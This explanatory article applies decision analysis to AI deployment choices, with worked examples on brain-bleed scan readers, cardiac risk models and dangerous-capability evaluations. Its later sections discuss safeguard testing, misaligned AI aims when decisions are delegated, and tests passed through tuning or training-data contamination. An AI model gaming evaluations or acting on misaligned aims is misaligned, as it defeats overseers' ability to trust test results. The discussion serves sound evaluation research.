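# Decision analysis for judging whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy

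## What does it mean to decide formally whether to deploy an AI system?

Decision analysis is a method for making choices whose results are uncertain. An analyst lists what the decision maker could do, what might turn out to be true, and how good or bad each combination would be, then estimates how likely each possibility is and works out which option does best on average. Businesses, public agencies and doctors have used the method since the 1960s. It applies to AI whenever someone must decide whether to use a system where its mistakes could hurt people, for example when a hospital is buying software that reads scans, a company is about to put driverless cars on public roads, or a developer is about to release a general-purpose language model. This is a go or no-go decision, though there are usually other options.

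Most of these systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a designer wrote. Nobody can tell from the design how such a system will behave in a new setting, so someone has to test it and then use the results to decide whether to deploy it.

The calculations in a decision analysis are short. Howard and Matheson (1984) write in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* that mistaking decision analysis for its diagrams is like confusing surgery with the scalpel. They say most of the work in a real analysis goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results.

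Decision analysis grew out of statistics. Howard Raiffa, a mathematician teaching at Columbia in the 1950s, came to think that the statistics in his courses was largely irrelevant to decisions, as he recalls in *Decision Analysis* (2002). After moving to Harvard he worked with Robert Schlaifer, a classicist the business school had brought in to teach statistics. In 1961 they published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which combined evidence from samples with a manager's own probabilities. They and their students collected such probabilities from specialists at DuPont and Ford. The specialists cooperated but were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. Ronald Howard at Stanford independently came up with the name "decision analysis" and published it in 1966. Raiffa's work with Ralph Keeney on choices with several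 conflicting goals became the 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

### The parts of the decision

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that reads emergency scans and flags those that seem to show bleeding in the brain. For now, it has two **options**, to deploy the tool or not. There are also two **uncertain states**: the tool works as well at the hospital as it did in the developer's tests, or it does not. The hospital does not know which state holds and cannot choose it.

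Each combination of option and state has a **consequence**, which the hospital measures in units of net benefit per year (benefits minus harms and costs). Deploying the tool gains 20 units if it works. If it doesn't work, deploying it loses 100 units, because staff waste time on false alarms and some patients with bleeds wait too long. Not deploying gives 0, because the hospital measures consequences relative to the current situation, in which some bleeds are already missed.

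Last come the **probabilities**. The hospital puts 0.9 on the tool working locally and 0.1 on it not working.

As a tree, the decision starts at a square, where the hospital chooses. Two branches leave the square. The branch for not deploying runs straight to an end point worth 0. The branch for deploying runs to a circle, where chance takes over, and splits there into one branch with probability 0.9 that ends at +20 and another with probability 0.1 that ends at −100. The analyst works backwards from the tips. At the circle, multiply each outcome by its probability and add:

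0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = 18 − 10 = +8

This is the **expected value** of deploying. At the square, pick the branch with the larger number. Since 8 beats 0, the hospital should deploy. (No actual year brings +8. The hospital gets +20 or −100, and whether an average is the right guide when one branch is a disaster is a fair question, to which there are several answers.)

Raiffa taught a decision tree with four steps: choose a test, see its result, choose what to do, and learn the truth. The hospital's tree has only the last two.

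The bad branch is realistic. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial tool on 844 emergency head scans from a Danish hospital. The tool correctly left 74% of scans without a bleed unflagged, compared with 94.3% in its clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. It found 55 of the 63 bleeds and raised 203 false alarms, while a first-year resident found more bleeds and raised fewer false alarms. The scans dated from 2021, and the vendor reports better figures for its newer version.

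The review *Radiology artificial intelligence* compared performance on the developers' own data with performance on outside data in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average. In 17 of the 77 it fell by more than 10%, and the worst drop was 44%. If the hospital takes "does not work locally" to mean any drop of more than 10%, these results suggest a probability of about 22%, more than twice the figure it assumed. But a 10% drop would hardly amount to a loss of 100 units. The hospital has to define the state and its consequence together, so that the probability and the loss describe the same event. The 22% is also only a rough estimate, because many of the studies in the review were small and used data from a single hospital.

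### Why a test score does not settle the matter

Test results alone do not determine whether to deploy, restrict, fix or stop a system, as Srivastava (2026) argues in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding from test evidence whether to authorise an AI system. One thing missing from a system's score is how serious the consequences of its errors are.

Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three regulator-cleared tools on the same 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. The weakest tool found 108 of the bleeds, missed 68 and raised 105 false alarms. Its accuracy was 95.6%, but a tool that never flagged anything would have scored 95.5%, with just three fewer correct scans.

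Accuracy produces this result because it treats a missed bleed and a needless second look as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove more generally that ranking systems by accuracy amounts to ranking them by expected loss, assuming both kinds of error are equally bad. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three.

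Their analysis also applies to the tool's settings. A scan reader usually produces a probability and flags every scan above some cut-off. If the probabilities are reliable, the best cut-off is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. For example, if a missed bleed is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should flag any scan with more than a 1% chance of a bleed. In Stockholm, all three tools ran at the vendors' default cut-offs. A hospital that uses a default cut-off is accepting someone else's judgment of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, probably without knowing what that judgment is.

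The other missing thing is what happens without the system. In Stockholm the on-call reader, usually a resident, found 152 of the 176 bleeds. The best of the three tools found 159. With that tool, the on-call reader would have found 169, so the tool adds 17 bleeds. (Järlevi and colleagues assume that the reader accepts every true alert and dismisses every false one, which is generous.) But this hospital also has a board-certified radiologist reread every scan within a few days. That second reader found 168 alone and would have found 174 with the tool, so the same tool with the same score adds only 6 bleeds to what the second reader finds.

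Whether to deploy an AI system depends on the consequences of its errors as well as on its accuracy. The popular rule of deploying a system once it matches a human leaves out those consequences. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial tool with the residents on call in Geneva. The tool found 84% of bleeds and the residents 96.4%, and the residents raised far fewer false alarms. The rule would have rejected the tool, which is a poor answer because the tool flagged six of the twelve bleeds that the residents missed. Whether finding six more bleeds in 2,153 scans justifies 101 false alarms depends on what a late diagnosis does to a patient and how busy the night shift is, which accuracy scores don't measure. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence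 Analysis*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) similarly argue that matching a human is at most a minimum standard. In one of their constructed examples, the less accurate of two systems is more useful for sorting documents, and which system is better can change with how much time analysts have to read the output.

People also change their habits once they have a tool. The theoretical paper *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision maker who gets advice from an AI and then decides how much further checking to do. Better advice can make the final decision worse, because the decision maker may stop checking before the advice is good enough to replace the checks. In the model, this can happen only when there are more than two possible states. A radiologist reading a head scan is in that situation, because they are looking for strokes and tumours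 as well as bleeds.

### The decision threshold

The hospital's 0.1 is a judgement, and the hospital will want to know how wrong it can be before the answer changes. Call the probability that the tool does not work locally *p*. Deploying is then worth 20 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, or 20 − 120*p*. Not deploying is worth 0. The two are equal when *p* = 20/120, about 17%. In general:

decision threshold = benefit / (benefit + loss)

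The rule is to deploy only if the probability of the bad state is below the threshold. At 10%, the probability is below the threshold, though not far below, so the hospital would deploy.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to loss, so a benefit of 200 and a loss of 1,000 would also give 17%. A different ratio gives a different threshold, so the right decision can change even if nobody has learned anything new about the tool.

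| Circumstances | Benefit | Loss | Threshold | Expected value at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital as described | 20 | 100 | 17% | +8 |
| A second radiologist already catches half of what the tool would add | 10 | 100 | 9% | −1 |
| The hospital gives double weight to harm that its own tool causes | 20 | 200 | 9% | −2 |
| Staff check the tool's output closely, which halves the damage | 20 | 50 | 29% | +13 |
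| Nobody reads unflagged scans until the next day | 20 | 400 | 5% | −22 |

The third row is a matter of values, and reasonable people differ on it. The plain calculation gives equal weight to a patient the tool harms and a patient it could have saved, but many hospitals and most courts would not.

Doctors have a version of the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reviews a rule that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The rule is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With B = 20 and H = 100, the threshold is 83%. The hospital should therefore deploy when it is at least 83% sure that the tool works, which is equivalent to the 17% threshold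 for the probability that it does not.

Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians have made little use of the rule because its thresholds often look implausibly far from what doctors do. They argue that this is partly due to double counting. The formula requires the probability and the consequences to be independent, but doctors often apply it to diseases defined by the very outcome the treatment should prevent. A hospital could make the same mistake by defining "does not work" as "harms patients" and then entering the harm again as the loss. It is safer to define the state by something the hospital can measure before anyone is harmed, such as the share of bleeds that the tool finds on local scans.

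### The options between yes and no

Nothing forces the hospital to choose between full use and none. It can also:

- restrict the tool, for instance to moving suspicious scans up the queue while a radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way;
- deploy in stages, starting with one department and widening as evidence comes in;
- test more before deciding;
- delay, and wait for a fix or a better version.

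Any of these options can be better than both full deployment and no deployment. Suppose that using the tool only to reorder the queue would gain 8 units a year if it works and lose 20 if it does not. At *p* = 10%, restricted use is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2, less than the 8 from full use, so the hospital should still deploy fully. At *p* = 20%, full use loses 4 units a year on average, while restricted use gains 2.4. There are now two thresholds instead of one. Full use is best up to about 13%, restricted use is best from there to about 29%, and above that the hospital should not use the tool.

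Medicine has a similar result for testing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease, one below which a doctor should withhold treatment and one above which the doctor should treat at once. Between them, the doctor should run a diagnostic test first.

A developer can test a learned model further by running it on real cases without using its results, as the Geneva department did. For three months the software analysed every emergency head scan and sent its results to a separate archive that no radiologist could open, so the department could measure its error rates without any patient's care depending on it. Deciding when to stop testing is harder. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, point out that a developer can fix or plan for the failures that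 testing finds, so the worry is the kinds it has not yet found. Their method gives an upper bound on the probability of those failures, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer can stop testing once the bound falls below a chosen limit. Setting that limit again requires weighing benefit against loss.

There is also a theoretical argument for restricting an AI to certain kinds of decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat handing decisions to an AI as an expected-value choice by someone unsure how accurate the AI is and how far its aims match their own. They prove that being willing to hand over every kind of decision makes sense only if the AI's aims are nearly identical to the person's. Handing over one kind of decision can make sense even when the aims differ noticeably, if the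 AI is accurate enough or can do things the person cannot. The proofs assume an AI that maximises expected utility, and Herrmann and colleagues concede that neural networks may not do this.

### Three families of method

The hospital's calculation made many assumptions, and three families of methods each address a different part of it. Value-of-information analysis deals with the uncertainty about *p*. It compares the expected value of deciding after a further test with that of deciding now, which shows whether three months of silent running would be worthwhile. Multi-criteria decision analysis deals with the units. Missed bleeds, night-shift workload, money and fairness between groups of patients have no common unit, so the analyst scores each option on each criterion and the decision maker states how much each criterion counts. Risk-informed evaluation deals with the −100. It breaks the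 harm into steps that someone can estimate, compares the result with a limit that the hospital or its regulator chose in advance, and uses engineering rules and judgement alongside the estimate.

Srivastava's *R-BED* resembles the risk-informed family. It is a specification that has not yet been tested in practice, and it deliberately produces no overall score. It defines the expected loss from a failure as the probability that the system fails, times the probability that the failure goes on to cause harm, times the severity of the harm. The Stockholm figures show why the probability that a failure causes harm needs its own estimate. The best tool there missed 17 bleeds. The on-call reader also missed 7 of those 17, and the second reader missed only 2, so the chance that one of these failures causes harm depends heavily on who else reads the scan. Those readers were working without the tool,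 though. A radiologist who has come to trust it may look less carefully at a scan it has passed, and would then miss more of the 17.

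## How much is one more test worth?

Before deciding whether to deploy the scan reader, the hospital could run it silently for a few weeks and compare its output with the radiologists' reports. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much this test is worth, and the hospital should run it if that value exceeds the cost.

As before, a tool that works locally brings 20 units a year, one that does not work loses 100, and the hospital estimates a 10% chance that the tool does not work. Deploying today therefore has an expected value of 8 units a year.

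### A test that is never wrong

Nine times out of ten, a test that always gives the right answer would find that the tool works, and the hospital would deploy it and gain 20. One time in ten, the test would find that the tool does not work, and the hospital would carry on as it is and gain 0. The average gain is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The hospital could already expect 8 without the test, so the test adds 10.

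This is the **expected value of perfect information** (EVPI). With *a* for the options, *s* for the uncertain state and E for an average over everything uncertain,

EVPI = E[ max over *a* of value(*a*, *s*) ] − max over *a* of E[ value(*a*, *s*) ]

In the first term the hospital learns the state and then chooses. In the second it chooses and then finds out.

No real test of the tool can be worth more than 10 units, so the hospital can reject any test that costs more without asking how good it is. In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville recommends this as a quick screen and adds a rule of thumb that a test costing more than half the EVPI isn't worthwhile either. He says he has no documentation for the one-half figure, and the next calculation shows why the hospital is better off ignoring it.

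### A test that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the silent run flags the tool 80% of the time if the tool does not work at this hospital (the detection rate) and 10% of the time if it does (the false-alarm rate). Multiplying the probability of each result, flagged or not, by the hospital's prior for whether the tool works gives the probability of each combination.

| Result | Tool works | Tool does not work | Total | Posterior that it does not work |
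|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.17 = 47% |
| Pass | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.02 / 0.83 = 2.4% |

The last column uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the tool does not work, given the test result. After a flag, this probability is 47%. The tool is still slightly more likely to work than not, because tools that work are much more common to begin with. But 47% is far above the decision threshold of one in six, so the hospital should not deploy. After a pass, the probability is 2.4%, so the hospital should deploy.

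With the test, the hospital gets 0 after a flag. After a pass it gets 20 − 120 × 0.024, about 17.1, and a pass comes up 83% of the time. The expected value is 14.2, against 8 without the test. The gain of 6.2 is the **expected value of sample information** (EVSI):

EVSI = E over results [ max over *a* of E[ value(*a*, *s*) given the result ] ] − max over *a* of E[ value(*a*, *s*) ]

A quicker calculation gives the same 6.2. The test stops the hospital from deploying a bad tool in 8% of cases, an expected gain of 0.08 × 100 = 8, and wrongly stops it from deploying a good one in 9% of cases, an expected loss of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8.

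Testing also takes time. If the silent run lasts eleven weeks, the hospital does without the tool for 11/52 of the year and gives up about 3 of the 14.2 units. After subtracting that loss, the test's net gain is 3.2 units. If the delay and everything else about the test took away 5.5 units instead of 3, the hospital would still gain 0.7, though the test would fail de Neufville's rule of thumb.

All this assumes the decision stands for one year. If the hospital would keep the tool for three years, the test is worth 18.6 and the loss from delay is still 3. The 18.6 is somewhat too high, since a hospital that deployed a bad tool might notice from its own use long before three years had passed. When the same choice recurs for many people, *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design*, a paper on clinical trials, multiplies the gain per person by the number of people affected each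 year and by the number of years the decision lasts.

### Tests that are worth nothing

A weaker test might have a detection rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. A flag from this test raises the probability that the tool does not work from 10% to 14%. That is still below the one-in-six threshold, so the hospital deploys the tool whether the test flags it or passes it. The EVSI is zero because the result cannot change the decision.

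A flag can change the hospital's decision only if the test's detection rate is at least 1.8 times its false-alarm rate. This threshold comes from the stakes and the prior (20/100 × 0.9/0.1), so the same test can be useful to one hospital but not to another. The table shows results of the better test, which has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, for hospitals with different levels of initial confidence.

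| Prior that the tool does not work | Best choice now | Value now | EVPI | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Deploy | 18.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | Deploy | 14.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | Deploy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| 1 in 6 | Either | 0 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| 22% | Do not deploy | 0 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| 50% | Do not deploy | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Information is worth most to a hospital whose probability for the bad case is at its decision threshold. A flag would not change the decision of a hospital that puts only 1% on the bad case, and a pass would not change the decision of one that puts 50% on it. If running the test lowers everyone's payoff by 3 units, it is worth running for priors between about 6% and 39%. Outside that range, the hospital should decide without it.

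The EVPI at 50% is 10, though, so a better test could still be worth as much as 10 to the doubtful hospital. A decision maker can use EVPI to judge whether the question matters and EVSI to judge whether this particular test answers it well enough.

### Learning one thing only

The hospital is also unsure how large the loss would be. Suppose it is equally likely to be 50 or 150, depending on how carefully staff check the tool's output. A consultant offers to find out which.

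Deploying is worth 18 − 5 = 13 if the loss is 50, and 18 − 15 = 3 if it is 150. The hospital deploys either way, so it should not pay the consultant anything. It would decide differently only if the loss exceeded 180.

This quantity is the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). It is the EVPI formula with only one parameter, call it φ, revealed before the choice:

EVPPI(φ) = E over φ [ max over *a* of E[ value(*a*, *s*) given φ ] ] − max over *a* of E[ value(*a*, *s*) ]

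*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for people who model public health, describes the value of learning one input exactly as the most that research into that input could be worth. Comparing these values is a better way to decide where to spend effort than looking for the most uncertain input. Here the loss varies threefold, but finding it out is worth 0, while finding out whether the tool works is worth 10.

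A test can also be worth more to an organisation that has prepared a fallback than to one that can only say yes or no. The hospital's restricted use from earlier, reordering the queue, gains 8 if the tool works and loses 20 if it does not. Suppose that loss varies between 10 and 30, in proportion to the loss from full use. If the consultant reports the high loss, restricted use is worth 7.2 − 3 = 4.2, compared with 3 for full use. The hospital would then switch, so the consultant's report is worth 0.6 on average.

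### Can free information do harm?

EVSI was never negative in any of these calculations. This follows from a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that for an ideal decision maker, deciding after a free observation is always at least as good, on average, as deciding without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

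This is because the decision maker can always ignore the result. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the formulas for deciding with and without the observation contain the same terms and differ only in the order of adding and picking the best act. In the hospital example, deploying contributes −6.2 to the average through the cases where the test flags the tool (0.09 × 20 − 0.08 × 100) and +14.2 through the cases where it passes. Without the test, the hospital has to choose one act for both, and deploying gives −6.2 + 14.2 = 8. With the test, it can choose the better act for each result, which gives 0 after a flag and 14.2 after a pass, for a total of 14.2. Picking the best act for each result and then adding can't give less than adding first and then picking.

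The proof is valid, so whenever a test does harm, one of the proof's assumptions has failed. Several of those assumptions are doubtful for AI systems.

The observation has to be free. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, spell out that this means it takes no money or time and gives up no opportunity. The usual obstacle is delay, as when patients go without a good tool while a hospital tests it.

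The test must also not change what it tests. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. For a learned model, the equivalent mistake is to let the test into the training data. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a model can find security holes in software. If the exact task was in the training set, the model may produce the solution from memory, in which case its score doesn't measure whether it can find new holes.

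The hospital that starts at 22% would not deploy without a test. Suppose the vendor has tuned the tool on the hospital's own test scans until it passes, without making it any better on other scans. Every tool now passes, so the true probability of a bad tool is still 22% after a pass. The hospital, still trusting the 0.8 and 0.1, believes the probability has dropped to 6% and deploys. It loses 6.4 units a year on average, where it would have lost nothing by never testing. This is consistent with Good, because an ideal decision maker would know what the vendor had done and would ignore the pass.

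Radiologists who hear that the tool passed may check its output less carefully, so a bad tool that slips through would do more damage. With the hospital's original numbers, the loss from a bad tool would have to rise from 100 to 410 before this harm outweighed the benefit of the test. In a case with a thinner margin, a smaller rise would be enough.

Finally, the decision maker has to respond sensibly to the result and know in advance that they will, an assumption Skyrms makes explicit. Even an excellent test doesn't help a manager under deadline who explains away every flag as a false alarm.

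Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. You glance at an unmarked clock whose hand has sixty possible positions, and can narrow it down to three neighbouring ones. For 60 cents, you can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. If the hand is at 53, your glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so you buy the even ticket and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so you would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow argue that you can't work out the true position by picking the middle of the three, because a glance does not tell you exactly which three positions it has left open. Whether evidence can really be like that is in dispute, but a test that records "pass" or "flag" avoids the problem.

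A more practical exception concerns people who cannot settle on a single probability. A hospital might only be willing to say that the chance of a bad tool is between 5% and 25%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold in general under the plausible existing rules for deciding with such ranges. Anyone who would rather give a range than a made-up number, which is a reasonable position on AI, therefore loses the theorem's guarantee.

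### A worked case from heart medicine

Health economists have used these methods for years to decide which trials to pay for. The fullest application to prediction models comes from Mohsen Sadatsafavi at the University of British Columbia and several co-authors. These models estimate a patient's risk of some event from facts such as age and blood pressure. They are much simpler than a scan reader, but they also learn from data and need testing before use on a new population.

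The first need is a unit of value. Suppose that doctors would give a stronger treatment to anyone whose risk of dying is above 2%. As with the scan reader's cut-off, that choice implies an exchange rate: one correct treatment makes up for 98/2 = 49 unnecessary ones. **Net benefit** uses this exchange rate to put everything in units of correct treatments, or true positives. For a threshold *z*,

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × *z* / (1 − *z*)

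where *z* / (1 − *z*) is 1/49 when *z* is 2%. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0. Treating everybody has some net benefit too, and a model is only useful if it beats both.

*Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes a case study of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs. The researchers fitted the model to 17,796 patients outside the United States and asked whether American doctors should use it, pretending at first that they had results for only 500 American patients. The net benefit was 0.0692 for the model and 0.0672 for treating everyone, a difference of 0.0020, which is equivalent to two more true positives per thousand patients.

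*Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with almost the same set-up, gives the counts for a sample of 500 patients. The model puts 149 of them below the 2% threshold, of whom 147 survived and two died. Sparing 147 people an unnecessary treatment is worth 147/49 = 3 true positives, and missing two people who needed it loses 2. The model's lead over treating everyone is therefore only one true positive in 500 patients. If four of the low-risk patients had died instead of two, treating everyone would have come out ahead.

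To find the EVPI, the 2023 study resampled the 500 patients with replacement 10,000 times, so each sample was a slightly different version of what the American population might be like. The model had the highest net benefit in 75.9% of the samples, and treating everyone did in the rest. In one sample, treating everyone scored 0.1010 and the model 0.0936, so a doctor who knew that sample reflected the true population would have gained 0.0074 by treating everyone instead of using the model. Across all the samples, the highest net benefit averaged 0.0699 and the model's averaged 0.0694. The EVPI is the difference, 0.0005.

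That is a quarter of the model's lead. It is small per patient, but the United States has about 800,000 heart attacks a year. If a national guideline covers all of them, 0.0005 per patient comes to 400 true positives a year, or equivalently 19,600 unnecessary treatments avoided. Sadatsafavi and colleagues conclude that more testing seems justified and that doctors should use the model in the meantime. In their view, a decision maker who only cares about the average should adopt whichever option has the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain it is, and the uncertainty matters only for whether to do more research.

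The 2025 study asks what a specific further test would be worth. Its fastest method runs as follows:

1. From what the first 500 patients show, draw a possible truth: a death rate, the share of deaths that the model catches, and the share of survivors that it correctly leaves alone.
2. Simulate a new study of 1,000 patients in which that is the truth.
3. Add the simulated results to the existing evidence and pick the strategy that now looks best.
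4. Record how well that strategy really does under the truth drawn in step 1.

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average over a million repetitions minus the value of deciding now. For 1,000 further patients, it is 0.00101 per decision. Over a year of decisions, that is equivalent to 806 more true positives or 39,500 fewer unnecessary treatments. Beyond about 4,000 patients, more data add almost no value.

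The 2025 study's EVSI is twice the 2023 study's EVPI, although a real test can't be worth more than a perfect one. The EVSI is still below the 2025 study's own EVPI, which is 0.00125, two and a half times the 2023 figure. The two EVPIs differ mostly because of their starting assumptions. The 2023 method uses the data from the 500 patients as they are, while the 2025 calculation begins with a flat prior, which treats every possible catch rate as equally likely before the data arrive. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary death that the model caught and one that it missed. The extra miss matters because the model missed only two real deaths. Putting the 2025 study's distributions through the net benefit formula shrinks the model's lead over treating everyone from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. The decision is then nearly a toss-up, and information is worth most when a decision is that close,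 as it was for the hospital on its threshold.

On the same evidence, perfect information would be worth 400 true positives a year or about 1,000, depending on a choice that most readers would skip over as technical. Both figures favour further testing, but in a closer case that choice might have changed the decision.

The method can also fail badly when the harm is rare. With a 1% threshold, none of the 500 patients below the threshold had died. Resampling patients who all survived can only produce more survivors, so the computed EVPI was zero in many of the 2023 study's small-sample simulations. Taken literally, a zero EVPI means that further testing has no value. An evaluator of an AI system that has not yet failed in testing has the same problem, and should start from a prior that allows for failures nobody has seen.

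These figures account only for uncertainty from small samples. They leave out the possibility that the 500 patients are unrepresentative, or that hospitals record blood pressure less carefully than trial staff do. They are measured in true positives, so they can't be compared directly with the dollar cost of a study. A true positive is a patient correctly picked out for stronger treatment, which is not necessarily a life saved. The scaling to 800,000 patients also assumes that a guideline panel decides for the whole country and that doctors follow it. A single hospital treating 200 heart attacks a year would gain a fifth of a true positive from the thousand extra patients, too little to justify collecting the data itself. Validation data are worth far more to a regulator or a vendor than to any one buyer, which is a good reason not to make buyers pay for them.

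An earlier paper, *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2022), applies the idea to building a model instead of testing it. A model trained on 1,000 patients gained 0.0006 over the best simple strategy, and a perfectly fitted model would have gained 0.0011, so more training data could nearly double the benefit. A developer with a fixed budget could compare the value of more training data with the value of more testing and spend the money on whichever is worth more.

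The same subtraction can also measure the value of the AI's advice. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an ideal decision maker who already had the human's judgement would gain from also seeing the AI's output. On tasks that included reading chest X-rays, the paper found that models with similar accuracy could differ in how much they added to what the human already knew.

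### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers of general-purpose models test them for abilities that someone could misuse, such as breaking into computer systems. The worth of such a test depends on the decision it informs. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the capability test is meant to establish whether safeguards are necessary, and attempts to break the safeguards then establish whether they are sufficient. A low score on the capability test supports the argument that misuse is implausible and the model needs no safeguards.

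Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards work but cause a loss of 1 unit because they turn away some legitimate users. Releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 100, and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. Without a test, the expected loss is 5 without safeguards and 1 with them, so the developer should use them. A perfect test would let it drop them in the 95% of cases where they are unnecessary, which reduces the expected loss by 0.95. The test can never be worth more than the 1 unit lost by using safeguards.

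An imperfect test can easily be worth nothing. If it has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a model that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. The developer should drop the safeguards only if that chance is below 1%, so it keeps them whatever the result. If the detection rate is 0.9 instead, the chance after a pass is 0.6%, the developer can drop the safeguards, and the test is worth 0.36. For most real tests, nobody knows the detection rate precisely enough to tell 0.8 from 0.9.

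This reasoning also helps decide which tests to run first. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the possible results into four cases, according to whether the model has dangerous capabilities without its safeguards and whether it refuses dangerous requests with them. If the model has the capabilities and complies with the requests, the developer must strengthen the safeguards before any release. If it has them and refuses, a restricted release may be safe. If it lacks the capabilities, release may be acceptable whether it refuses or not, so the refusal test has no value for that decision. The paper points out that the test is still useful for the next decision, because a more capable successor with the same weak refusals would be dangerous.

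Most recent work on choosing evaluations by their effect on decisions stops at advice of this kind. Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to name the decision before they design the test, then work out who might cause harm and how, which abilities would make the difference, and what level of ability would be dangerous. In their running example, the decision maker worries about software developers attacking critical infrastructure from the inside. These developers already know the target, so there is no point in testing whether the model can help them scout it from outside. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks evaluators to state which results would lead to which actions. *From More to Better* (2026) argues that every metric should have a clear role in decisions. For example, whether a coding agent's weakness at one debugging task should block release depends on how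 often users meet the problem and how serious it is. These recommendations are sensible and amount to asking whether the EVSI is zero, but they don't help anyone choose between two tests that might both change the decision.

Formal calculations are rarer. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to the hospital's calculation. To decide which company pilots to fund, it uses EVPI as an upper limit on a pilot's value and EVSI to value the specific experiment. The framework recommends against a pilot if its EVSI is below its cost and no other reason for it is stated. The cases are synthetic. In one, an agent handles 300 refund cases a day, and staff can check 600. Expected losses without any checking would be $219,000 a year, below the company's limit of $300,000, so the pilot would pass whether or not the checking works. The company then wants to handle 1,644 cases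 a day. To stay within the limit, it would need to catch 75% of unsafe refunds, but the same staff would catch about 31%.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a company that repeatedly evaluates an agent already in use. They prove that if repairs cannot respond to the findings, because there is nobody to make them or because the schedule is fixed, the evaluation is worth nothing, however large the sample. They also work out how often to test. Under simplifying assumptions, the best interval between evaluations is roughly

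√( 2 × cost of an evaluation / (cost of being wrong × rate of drift) )

so an agent whose behaviour drifts four times as fast needs testing twice as often. The agent they studied conducts job interviews, and from March to August 2026 the company scored its interviews roughly every two weeks. Changes that affected the agent's behaviour reached the live system only three times, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. A problem found in late April therefore had to wait until mid-July for a fix. By their estimate, an evaluation goes out of date after about five weeks, though that figure is imprecise and rests on a few sudden shifts. The agent did improve over the period. Zhang and Esposito don't claim that the evaluations caused the improvement, because they had no unevaluated agent to compare it with.

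There is very little work on this question for dangerous capabilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, formally model how testing can miss that a model has crossed a danger threshold. They place tests on a scale of severity, and test sensitivity can differ between parts of the scale. In one example, the developer tests thoroughly to just past the threshold and very little beyond that. The chance of never noticing the crossing is about 10% with sensitive tests and about 40% with tests a quarter as sensitive. If the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, the chance is above 80% in both cases.

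These are detection rates, one of the inputs to an EVSI calculation. Bova and colleagues deliberately leave out the harms, so their model can't be used to calculate how much the better tests are worth. If we borrow the hospital's numbers for illustration, with a 10% chance of a bad system, a loss of 100 and no false alarms, a test that misses 10% of bad systems is worth 9 units and one that misses 40% is worth 6. A developer could then ask whether moving to the better test costs less than 3 units.

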